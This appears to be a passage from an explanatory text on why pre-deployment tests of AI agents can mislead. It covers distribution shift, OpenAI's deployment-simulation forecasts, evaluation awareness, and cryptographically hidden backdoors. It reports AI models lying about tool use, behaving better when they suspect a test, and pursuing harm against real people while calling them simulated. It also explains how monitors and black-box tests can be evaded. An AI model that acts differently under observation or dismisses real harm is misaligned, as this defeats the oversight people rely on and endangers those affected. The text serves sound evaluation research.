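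Testers can avoid relying on the first premise if they can look inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, cites a blind contest to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for reading the model's internal states clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. The paper adds that independent verifiers don't have this kind of access under current regulations.

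Srivastava calculates how many deployment samples a tester would need to estimate the harm rate using a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal state to tell whether the model has entered its dangerous mode. With a probe that is right 90 percent of the time in both modes, the tester would need about 62,000 samples to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A tester who could run the agent on deployment samples and score its behaviour directly would need only about 740. In this theorem, then, access to deployment data helps the tester more than access to the model's internal state.

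A tester might also search for the situations that trigger harmful actions instead of sampling at random. Srivastava proves that searching doesn't help when these triggers are scattered without any pattern, because each query is equally likely to hit one. In that proof, however, the triggers are on average as rare in deployment as in the test. To make them common in deployment but impossible to find in testing, Srivastava has to assume that somebody in deployment has a secret key for producing them. A thief who has planted a backdoor might have such a key, but an ordinary user, such as a plumber who photographs his bills, does not. A tester who thinks of photographs can add some to the test.

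Liu accepts that tests are useful for finding faults and estimating risk under the tested distribution, but concludes that they can certify an agent for deployment only together with a bridge assumption. This assumption links the agent's behaviour in the test to its behaviour in deployment.

### Bridge assumptions and what they cost

Suppose the testers now include photographs. Of 3,000 clean episodes, 300 (10 percent) have a photographed invoice, while the share in the household is still 30 percent. The testers' claims about the household depend on which assumption they are willing to defend.

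The bound of 1 in 1,000 would carry over unchanged if P and Q were equal, which is the simplest assumption, but here they differ in their share of photographs. To make them equal, testers have to draw their cases at random from real use, which requires access to private data, and keep drawing new ones in case that use changes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that text on the web changes strongly over time, and that methods that account for when scores were recorded predict a model's later performance better than an average of all its past scores.

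Testers can also correct for a known difference. They divide episodes into kinds, find each kind's share in the test and in deployment, and assume that the harm rate within a kind is the same in both. In the worst case, all the harm is in the kind that the test most underrepresents, so the bound becomes

(3/n) × the largest ratio of deployment share to test share

For photographs the ratio is 30/10, so the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If the test omits a kind of input, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. The correction also fails if the testers photographed clean bills on a desk and the household photographs crumpled ones in a van, because the harm rate for photographs then differs between the test and deployment.

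A third possibility is to assume only that P and Q are not too far apart. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Since a harmful action is an event, its probability cannot differ by more than this:

deployment harm rate ≤ test harm rate + total variation distance

If the share of photographs is the only difference, the distance is 0.2, and the bound is 0.1 + 20, or 20.1 percent. This is much higher than 0.3 percent because it allows for harm with every additional photograph and does not use the 300 clean tests that included a photograph. More testing would reduce only the 0.1 percent. To claim a rate below 1 in 100, the household would need a distance below 0.009.

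Even the figure of 0.2 depends on treating all typed invoices as alike. Two inboxes share hardly any messages word for word, so without such grouping the distance between them is close to 1 and the inequality is uninformative. It is useful only after someone decides which differences matter, and that decision is itself a bridge assumption.

Finally, testers may know something about how the system is built. If every payment passes through a gate that receives only the amount, the recipient and the day's total, then the form of the invoice cannot affect whether the gate blocks the payment. Testers can then cover amounts and totals thoroughly and ignore the photographs, but somebody has to establish that the gate works as described and that no payment can bypass it.

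People can check some of these assumptions after release. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that nobody can confirm assumptions about a program's surroundings until those surroundings are fixed, and propose monitoring the assumptions while the program runs. The household's software could raise an alert when photographs exceed 10 percent of invoices. The alert might come after the first wrong payment. It might also never come, because the monitor will count no photographs if the email program converts them to text first. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a separate check, before release, that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption.

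*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes publishing each result as a certificate that states a confidence bound, the assumptions behind it, and its scope. The scope lists the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the system's parts are connected. A certificate applies only within its scope, so a new model or a different mix of tasks requires a new certificate.

### Replaying real conversations

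OpenAI has tried to bring Q closer to P by building its tests from real use. It presents the method, Deployment Simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full results. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
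2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allowed it, and excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. P in this study therefore covers only part of ChatGPT use.

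The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate speech, and most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

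The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
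| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall when the change was large. In disallowed-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time. With only 13 disallowed-content cases, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be as low as 64 percent. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

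Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). They attribute this partly to the similarity between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in many categories, and partly to a constant bias in the simulation.

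The simulation beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and lost to it in 6 of the other 9. This is encouraging, because developers most need to know about large changes. But they only learn which rates changed a lot after release, so they can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The real rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on that forecast, then exceeded the limit more than threefold. It would have failed if OpenAI had instead assumed no change from GPT-5.2, which would have given a forecast of 11.0.

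### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real system or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since these conversations are the same kind the model sees in real use, any difference between the replay's rates and GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the simulation. The effect of the change in users' messages is the difference between this replay and the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations.

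The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type. But the result is weaker evidence about changed inputs than it looks, because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a model gains a major new ability or tool. They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation,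 but it still suggests that testers should use the most recent conversations they have.

The method can also find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new. Williams and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that no new type of misbehaviour occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the search finds every type that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is a single, fairly common behaviour that the search found in retrospect.

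OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A harm that occurs once in 10 million would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. If 200,000 replays show no harm, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 67,000, assuming a perfect simulation. If the real rate could again be 21 times the simulated one, the bound would be about 1 in 3,200.

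Each replay also covers only one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Extra turns may not help in forecasting hate speech, but a series of payments that each look correct can break a rule like the household's daily cap.

### When another model plays the tools

Replaying an agent is harder, because each step depends on what its tools return. Rebuilding every file, website and account as it was at the time is often infeasible, and letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI instead has another language model write the tools' responses.

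Williams and colleagues tried this by taking about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4 and replaying them with GPT-5.5. The model simulating the tools could consult the record of the original task and a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to live network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original task.

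In a test of the simulation's realism, GPT-5.4 saw two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the additional materials and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This result shows that the simulated endings had no differences from real ones that GPT-5.4 could reliably spot. If a perfect judge did no better than chance, the total variation distance between real and simulated endings would be zero, and harm rates would be the same in both. But GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge and may have missed some differences.

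Rare errors would hardly affect the score. Suppose the simulation goes wrong in 1 task in 1,000, and the judge notices every time but guesses on the rest. The judge would still choose the simulated ending 49.95 percent of the time. If those errors fell on the tasks in which the real agent would have deleted the wrong files, the simulation could miss every deletion and still pass the test. The original record is also least useful when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, and many of its new harms would presumably occur there.

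Comparing behaviour rates gives more direct evidence. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. But this should be the easiest case, because the simulation had access to records from the same model it was testing.

A simulation of the household assistant's tools could easily look up a bank balance, but it would have to invent the plumber's answer to an email. If real plumbers argue about late fees and simulated ones don't, the test won't show how the assistant responds to that pressure.

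OpenAI later used the method to compare two newer models on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautions that its alignment tests are limited by models' ability to recognise them. This ratio is more trustworthy than either model's rate alone if the simulation's errors affect both models equally.

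### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

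With the public data, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance, which is better than one might expect from data two to three years out of date. When the grader could not see the models' written reasoning, as would usually be the case for an outside evaluator, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

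In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) picked out six categories of behaviour that seemed closest to the work of agents, such as misreporting finished work and lying about tools. The errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The equal-distributions assumption fails here because WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About two thirds of its conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. To test the household assistant, an outside evaluator would need public records of agents using tools, which Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to help create.

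### When the records leave out details

Once an agent is in use, its records come from P, so testers don't need a bridge assumption about the inputs while use stays the same. But the records can still be misleading in other ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows or overrides each planned movement. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger.

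Some failures are hard to identify even with complete logs. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if a nervous user cancels an AI agent's task halfway, nobody knows whether the agent would have broken a rule, so counting the episode as clean would make the agent's record look better than the evidence supports.

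Salako and Muhammad focus on logs that record when the monitor failed but not how. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which uses worst-case priors. In their scenarios, the assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that the monitor fails in at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in an upper bound.

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after a single failure it can matter a great deal. In one scenario, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, while one who doesn't know the type calculates that about a thousandth as many would be enough. If the assessor also allows for the possibility that a good monitor would never make this kind of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.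 These scenarios are illustrations, not data from real cars.

Two versions of the household assistant show why. The good version breaks the cap once in 10,000 episodes and never leaks personal data. The bad version leaks personal data once in 1,000 episodes and never breaks the cap. If the log shows one incident but not its type, the bad version is ten times as likely to have produced it, but about 2,560 clean episodes would offset that evidence. If the log shows that the incident was a leak, the good version could not have produced it, however many clean episodes the log also contains.

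The method is conservative only about the evidence it is given, so its name may mislead an assessor who uses the vaguer log into thinking the calculation is cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every type of failure consistent with the log and reporting the lowest confidence. For the household, that means treating the incident as a leak until someone finds out what it was.

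## Agents that recognise a test

The testers missed the problem with photographed invoices because their tests included none, and they could fix that by adding some. An agent that recognises tests is harder to test because its conduct depends on whether it treats the consequences as real. More tests of the same recognisable kind don't help, since the agent behaves the same way in each.

Suppose the household assistant suspects a test in 99 percent of test episodes and 5 percent of real ones. It never breaks the cap when it suspects a test, and it breaks the cap in 1 percent of other episodes. Its harm rate is then 0.01 percent in testing and 0.95 percent at home. It has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without breaking the cap, and that result would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the true rate at home. Only about 30 of the 3,000 episodes showed how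 the assistant usually behaves at home, and 30 clean episodes support a bound of only about 10 percent. If the assistant recognised every test, it would never break the cap in testing, so running more episodes would not reveal the problem.

Testers could correct for this, as they did for photographs, if they could sort episodes by whether the agent suspected a test, but usually they can't. An agent can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. If its training consisted largely of graded exercises, it may have learned to take more care with anything that looks like one.

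To judge how serious the problem is for a particular agent, testers need to know whether it can tell tests from real use, whether it considers this unprompted, and whether it then acts differently.

### Can models tell?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests when asked directly. The benchmark, from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether somebody will use the output or score it. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

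Each model's result is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In all three commercial families the newest model scored highest, with OpenAI's scores rising from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. These companies have since released stronger models, which probably recognise tests even better.

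Li and colleagues also found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The new benchmark therefore chooses questions for each model separately. The second bias comes from the model that wrote the real-use transcripts. Every judging model rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the writing model explained 11.25 percent of the variance in scores, when it should have explained none, and this was enough to change the ranking of models. Li and colleagues propose a partial correction, but the figures for the 12 models don't include it.

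A model's score at spotting tests when asked has been treated as an upper limit on what it would notice by itself, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

OpenAI's study of Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, shows how easily a model can recognise traditional tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Much of the traditional material was recognisable from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified involved users who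 were trying out the model themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

Making a test prompt's format less test-like may not stop an agent from recognising the test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, compared six fairly small models and found that the smallest relied on the prompt's format, while the larger ones often recognised a test from its context.

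### Do they consider it unprompted?

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is in one during a task. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight in general appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 percent of runs in those tests.

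How often an agent appears to recognise a test can depend heavily on whether anyone asks it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model Mythos 5 through simulated security exercises that were really alignment tests. The model raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2 percent of runs, but identified the purpose in 45 percent when asked afterwards.

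One explanation is that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) added a sentence to a test scenario telling models to say whether they were in an evaluation, and found that some took this instruction as a sign that they were. The other explanation is that the model had already recognised the test but did not mention this in its reasoning.

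Testers who count only written mentions can't distinguish these explanations, and may draw the wrong conclusion from a falling count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK institute for two Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11 percent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3 percent. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent.

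### Recognition that leaves no written trace

Donnelly and colleagues asked whether researchers could use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to detect that it had recognised a test without writing this down. To check a detector, they needed a model whose recognition they could observe, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, and to mention neither tests nor the sign in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 percent of answers normally and in 94 percent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. When the instructions said that it was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1 percent of answers on every dataset.

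The researchers then tried three families of detection methods, none of which used information about the sign. On four datasets, the best methods in each family had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. On one dataset, all three scored close to 0.5.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of model activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7. But the activations could differ merely because the prompts do. For example, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions would score well without showing whether the model had recognised any particular question as a test.

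The experiment with the sign used a single model, which produced the sign mostly in response to exam-like questions and hardly ever in agent tasks. It shows that detection is unreliable in a fairly easy case, but provides little evidence about how often agents recognise tests silently.

### Does suspicion change what an agent does?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks for robots. Each task combined a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the model had to clear away a knife, and the only free surface was a child's toy box. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The two other open-weight models in the study also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test.

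This could mean that suspicion makes a model more careful, but it could also be because suspicion was most common in the settings where models were safest anyway. Alt ran every task in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek was unsafe in 2 percent of episodes in the plainest chat setting and 80 percent in the simulator. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19 percent of single-answer episodes but only 6 percent of step-by-step ones.

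The mix of episode types could produce a difference close to the one Alt found, even if suspicion had no effect. Suppose a model is unsafe in 20 percent of 440 single-answer episodes and 70 percent of 220 step-by-step episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40 percent of the single-answer episodes and 10 percent of the step-by-step ones, it will be unsafe in 26 percent of the episodes where it suspects a test and 41 percent of the others. An especially blatant danger could also make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

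Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence of cause, but their results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite two such studies. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

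The direction also varies. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) made models more or less aware of tests by steering them, which means altering their activations as they run. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an experiment in which models were told that safety researchers were about to review their responses. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features linked to fake or suspicious content.

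| Model | What the experimenters changed | Result | More awareness went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Steered it to be less aware of tests | It carried out 42 percent of harmful tasks instead of 20 percent | Safer conduct |
| QwQ | Steered it to be more aware of tests | It carried out 56 percent of harmful tasks instead of 36 percent | Less safe conduct |
| Qwen3-235B | Announced a review by safety researchers | It refused harmful requests more often, by 22 percentage points | Safer conduct |
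| Claude Opus 4.7 | Announced a review by safety researchers | It refused harmful requests less often, by 34 percentage points | Less safe conduct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steered it against "fake content" features | It mentioned tests less and misbehaved more | Safer conduct |

Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts behind the two review results, so searching the reasoning for such mentions would have missed both changes.

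The results may differ in direction because models that suspect a test can interpret its purpose differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Similarly, in one of Alt's episodes, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, concluded that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

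These experiments have weaknesses. A model may treat the announcement of a review as an instruction to be careful, or as permission to answer. Steering a model against features for suspicious content might also make it worse at spotting a scam. The evidence is still good enough to conclude that recognising a test can change a model's conduct. But testers can't use it to apply a standard correction to a clean record, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

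### When an agent thinks nothing is real

An agent that suspects a safety test has a reason to behave well, whereas one that believes its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in misbehaving. For example, if it believes its payments move no money, it may see no harm in breaking the cap, so a test could overstate how often it would do so in real use. The same belief is dangerous if the agent still holds it when the payments are real.

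In July 2026, during a security exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise and described them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the task in a sealed simulation, with up to 16 added pieces of information showing that the target was a real person. Given enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it still continued in every run.

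Mythos 5's belief that the target was simulated may have been more an excuse for carrying on than the reason it did. When asked whether the target was real, the model often gave invalid reasons for doubting it, such as that the person used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encourages it, but they lacked the training data to check.

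The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took the attack to its last stage in 60 percent of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer, but they suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 32 percent of runs. In 89 percent of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real ones.

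Agents also mistake real situations for simulated ones in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that such beliefs appear in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend counting harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the agent said that nothing was real. That seems right, since an agent that wrongly dismisses a real person as simulated could do the same harm in deployment.

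### Hidden triggers that no test can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what tests can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger that no black-box test, which only supplies inputs and inspects outputs, will find in a feasible amount of computing time.

The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. As Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, the trainer starts with an ordinary model and adds a module that checks each input for a valid signature. The model behaves normally unless the module finds one and changes the output. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the change, and the proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that this is infeasible. If each guess had a 1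 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ chance of including a valid signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about classifiers, but their idea could also apply to an agent. A thief who trained the household's assistant could make it pay any invoice whose reference number is a valid signature. This assistant would be an example of Liu's unsafe twin, the agent that looks identical to a safe one in every test. The household couldn't rule out such a trigger by testing, so they would need a reason to trust whoever trained the model. Inspecting the model might reveal an added module, but for one training method, the researchers also built a trigger that stays hidden even from someone who can see the whole model and its training data.

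The proof doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such triggers. Somebody has to build the module and keep the key, and there is no known reason a model would develop an unforgeable signature check by accident. An agent that recognises tests relies on much cruder cues, such as exam formatting or an implausible story, which testers can find and vary.

The hidden trigger does nothing until someone with the key uses it, so it would never affect a household that no such person targets. If an agent behaves well only in tests, however, ordinary daily use is enough to trigger its bad behaviour.

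### Making tests more realistic

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. Alt found that models often suspected a test when a danger appeared immediately, and so put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used extra computing power to make tests more realistic and ran coding agents inside software like that used in real deployments. Combining the two made tests more realistic than either did alone. Deployment Simulation goes further, and GPT-5.2 took conversations from it for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

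That match is an average over mostly ordinary conversations, and a model could still recognise the rare ones in which harm is possible. Replays may also contain traces of the older model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation with another model's text, but the original model's influence on the scores remained.

A more basic difficulty is that some tasks look like tests however realistic their surroundings are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. In Rivasseau's scenario, a chief executive tells an agent to delete the messages of a whistleblower who is bleeding in the basement. Better software around the agent wouldn't make that story more believable.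 The household assistant is easier to test because a plumber's $400 invoice is ordinary.

### Testing with suspicion switched off

Testers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its awareness of tests by steering those activations. When Abdelnabi and Salem did this with QwQ on a set of harmful requests, signs of awareness fell from 22.9 percent of responses to none. Singh and Chaudhary combined steering with rewritten prompts and changed their models' behaviour on about 71 percent of 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness.

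Steering may stop the agent from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. It also alters the agent, so the results apply to a version that nobody will deploy. If the agent becomes more harmful, testers have found a possible problem to investigate. If it stays harmless, they have only modest reassurance, because they can't confirm that it no longer suspects a test. Outside evaluators usually can't steer closed models.

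### Watching real use

An agent's actions have real consequences in real use, so nobody has to disguise a test. Developers can compare harm rates before and after release, as OpenAI did. A higher rate after release would show that the tests were misleading in some way, but not necessarily that the agent had recognised them.

Monitors can still miss harm in real use, particularly when they rely on the agent's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

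Monitoring real use also reveals harm only after it has happened to somebody. The household assistant described at the start of this section, with its harm rate of 0.95 percent at home, would have a 94 percent chance of breaking the cap at least once in a limited release of 300 episodes. The developer would probably discover the problem, but the release would cause about three real breaches on average.

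## Forecasting rare harm when use grows

A limited release of 300 episodes would probably include at least one harmful episode if 0.95 percent of episodes were harmful. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the release has a 74 percent chance of showing no harm, but a million episodes would contain about 1,000 harmful ones. Developers therefore need to estimate how much harm an agent will do at a scale far beyond their tests.

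As with repeated attacks, if p is the harm rate per episode, the probability of at least one harmful episode in N is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an agent causes harm in an average of one in a million episodes, the chance of at least one harmful episode is 0.1 percent over 1,000 episodes and 63 percent over a million. Testers can't run enough harm-free episodes to keep up with this growth. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any harm in a million episodes is at most 5 percent, they would need about 58 million test episodes with no harm.

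The formula assumes that episodes are independent and that p stays the same. Without independence, the expected number of harmful episodes is still Np, but the chance of at least one changes. If harms come in bursts, for example after a faulty update, more deployments have no harmful episodes, and the rest have many at once. The formula also uses a single rate for all requests, although some are far more dangerous than others. Forecasters can use those differences to learn something even from a test without failures.

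### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query can produce a safe reply on one try and a harmful one on another. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Testers can sample many replies, or, if they are looking for one fixed sentence, compute its probability directly from the model.
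2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and puts very small probabilities on a convenient scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 scores, S is about 1/1,000, and for the second highest about 2/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
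5. For a deployment with n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest query.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose tail is approximately straight on this scale.

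For a simplified example, suppose testers send the household assistant 1,000 emails asking for personal data. One email in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of emails | Chance of a leak from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
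| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

Sending each of the 1,000 test emails once would almost certainly cause no leak, but according to the forecast, a much larger deployment is likely to include some dangerous emails.

Small risks add up, so the riskiest query isn't the only concern. If 100,000 emails each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They compute it as 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries, where p is each query's chance of causing harm, and use the fitted line for queries rarer than any in the test.

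### How accurate the forecasts were

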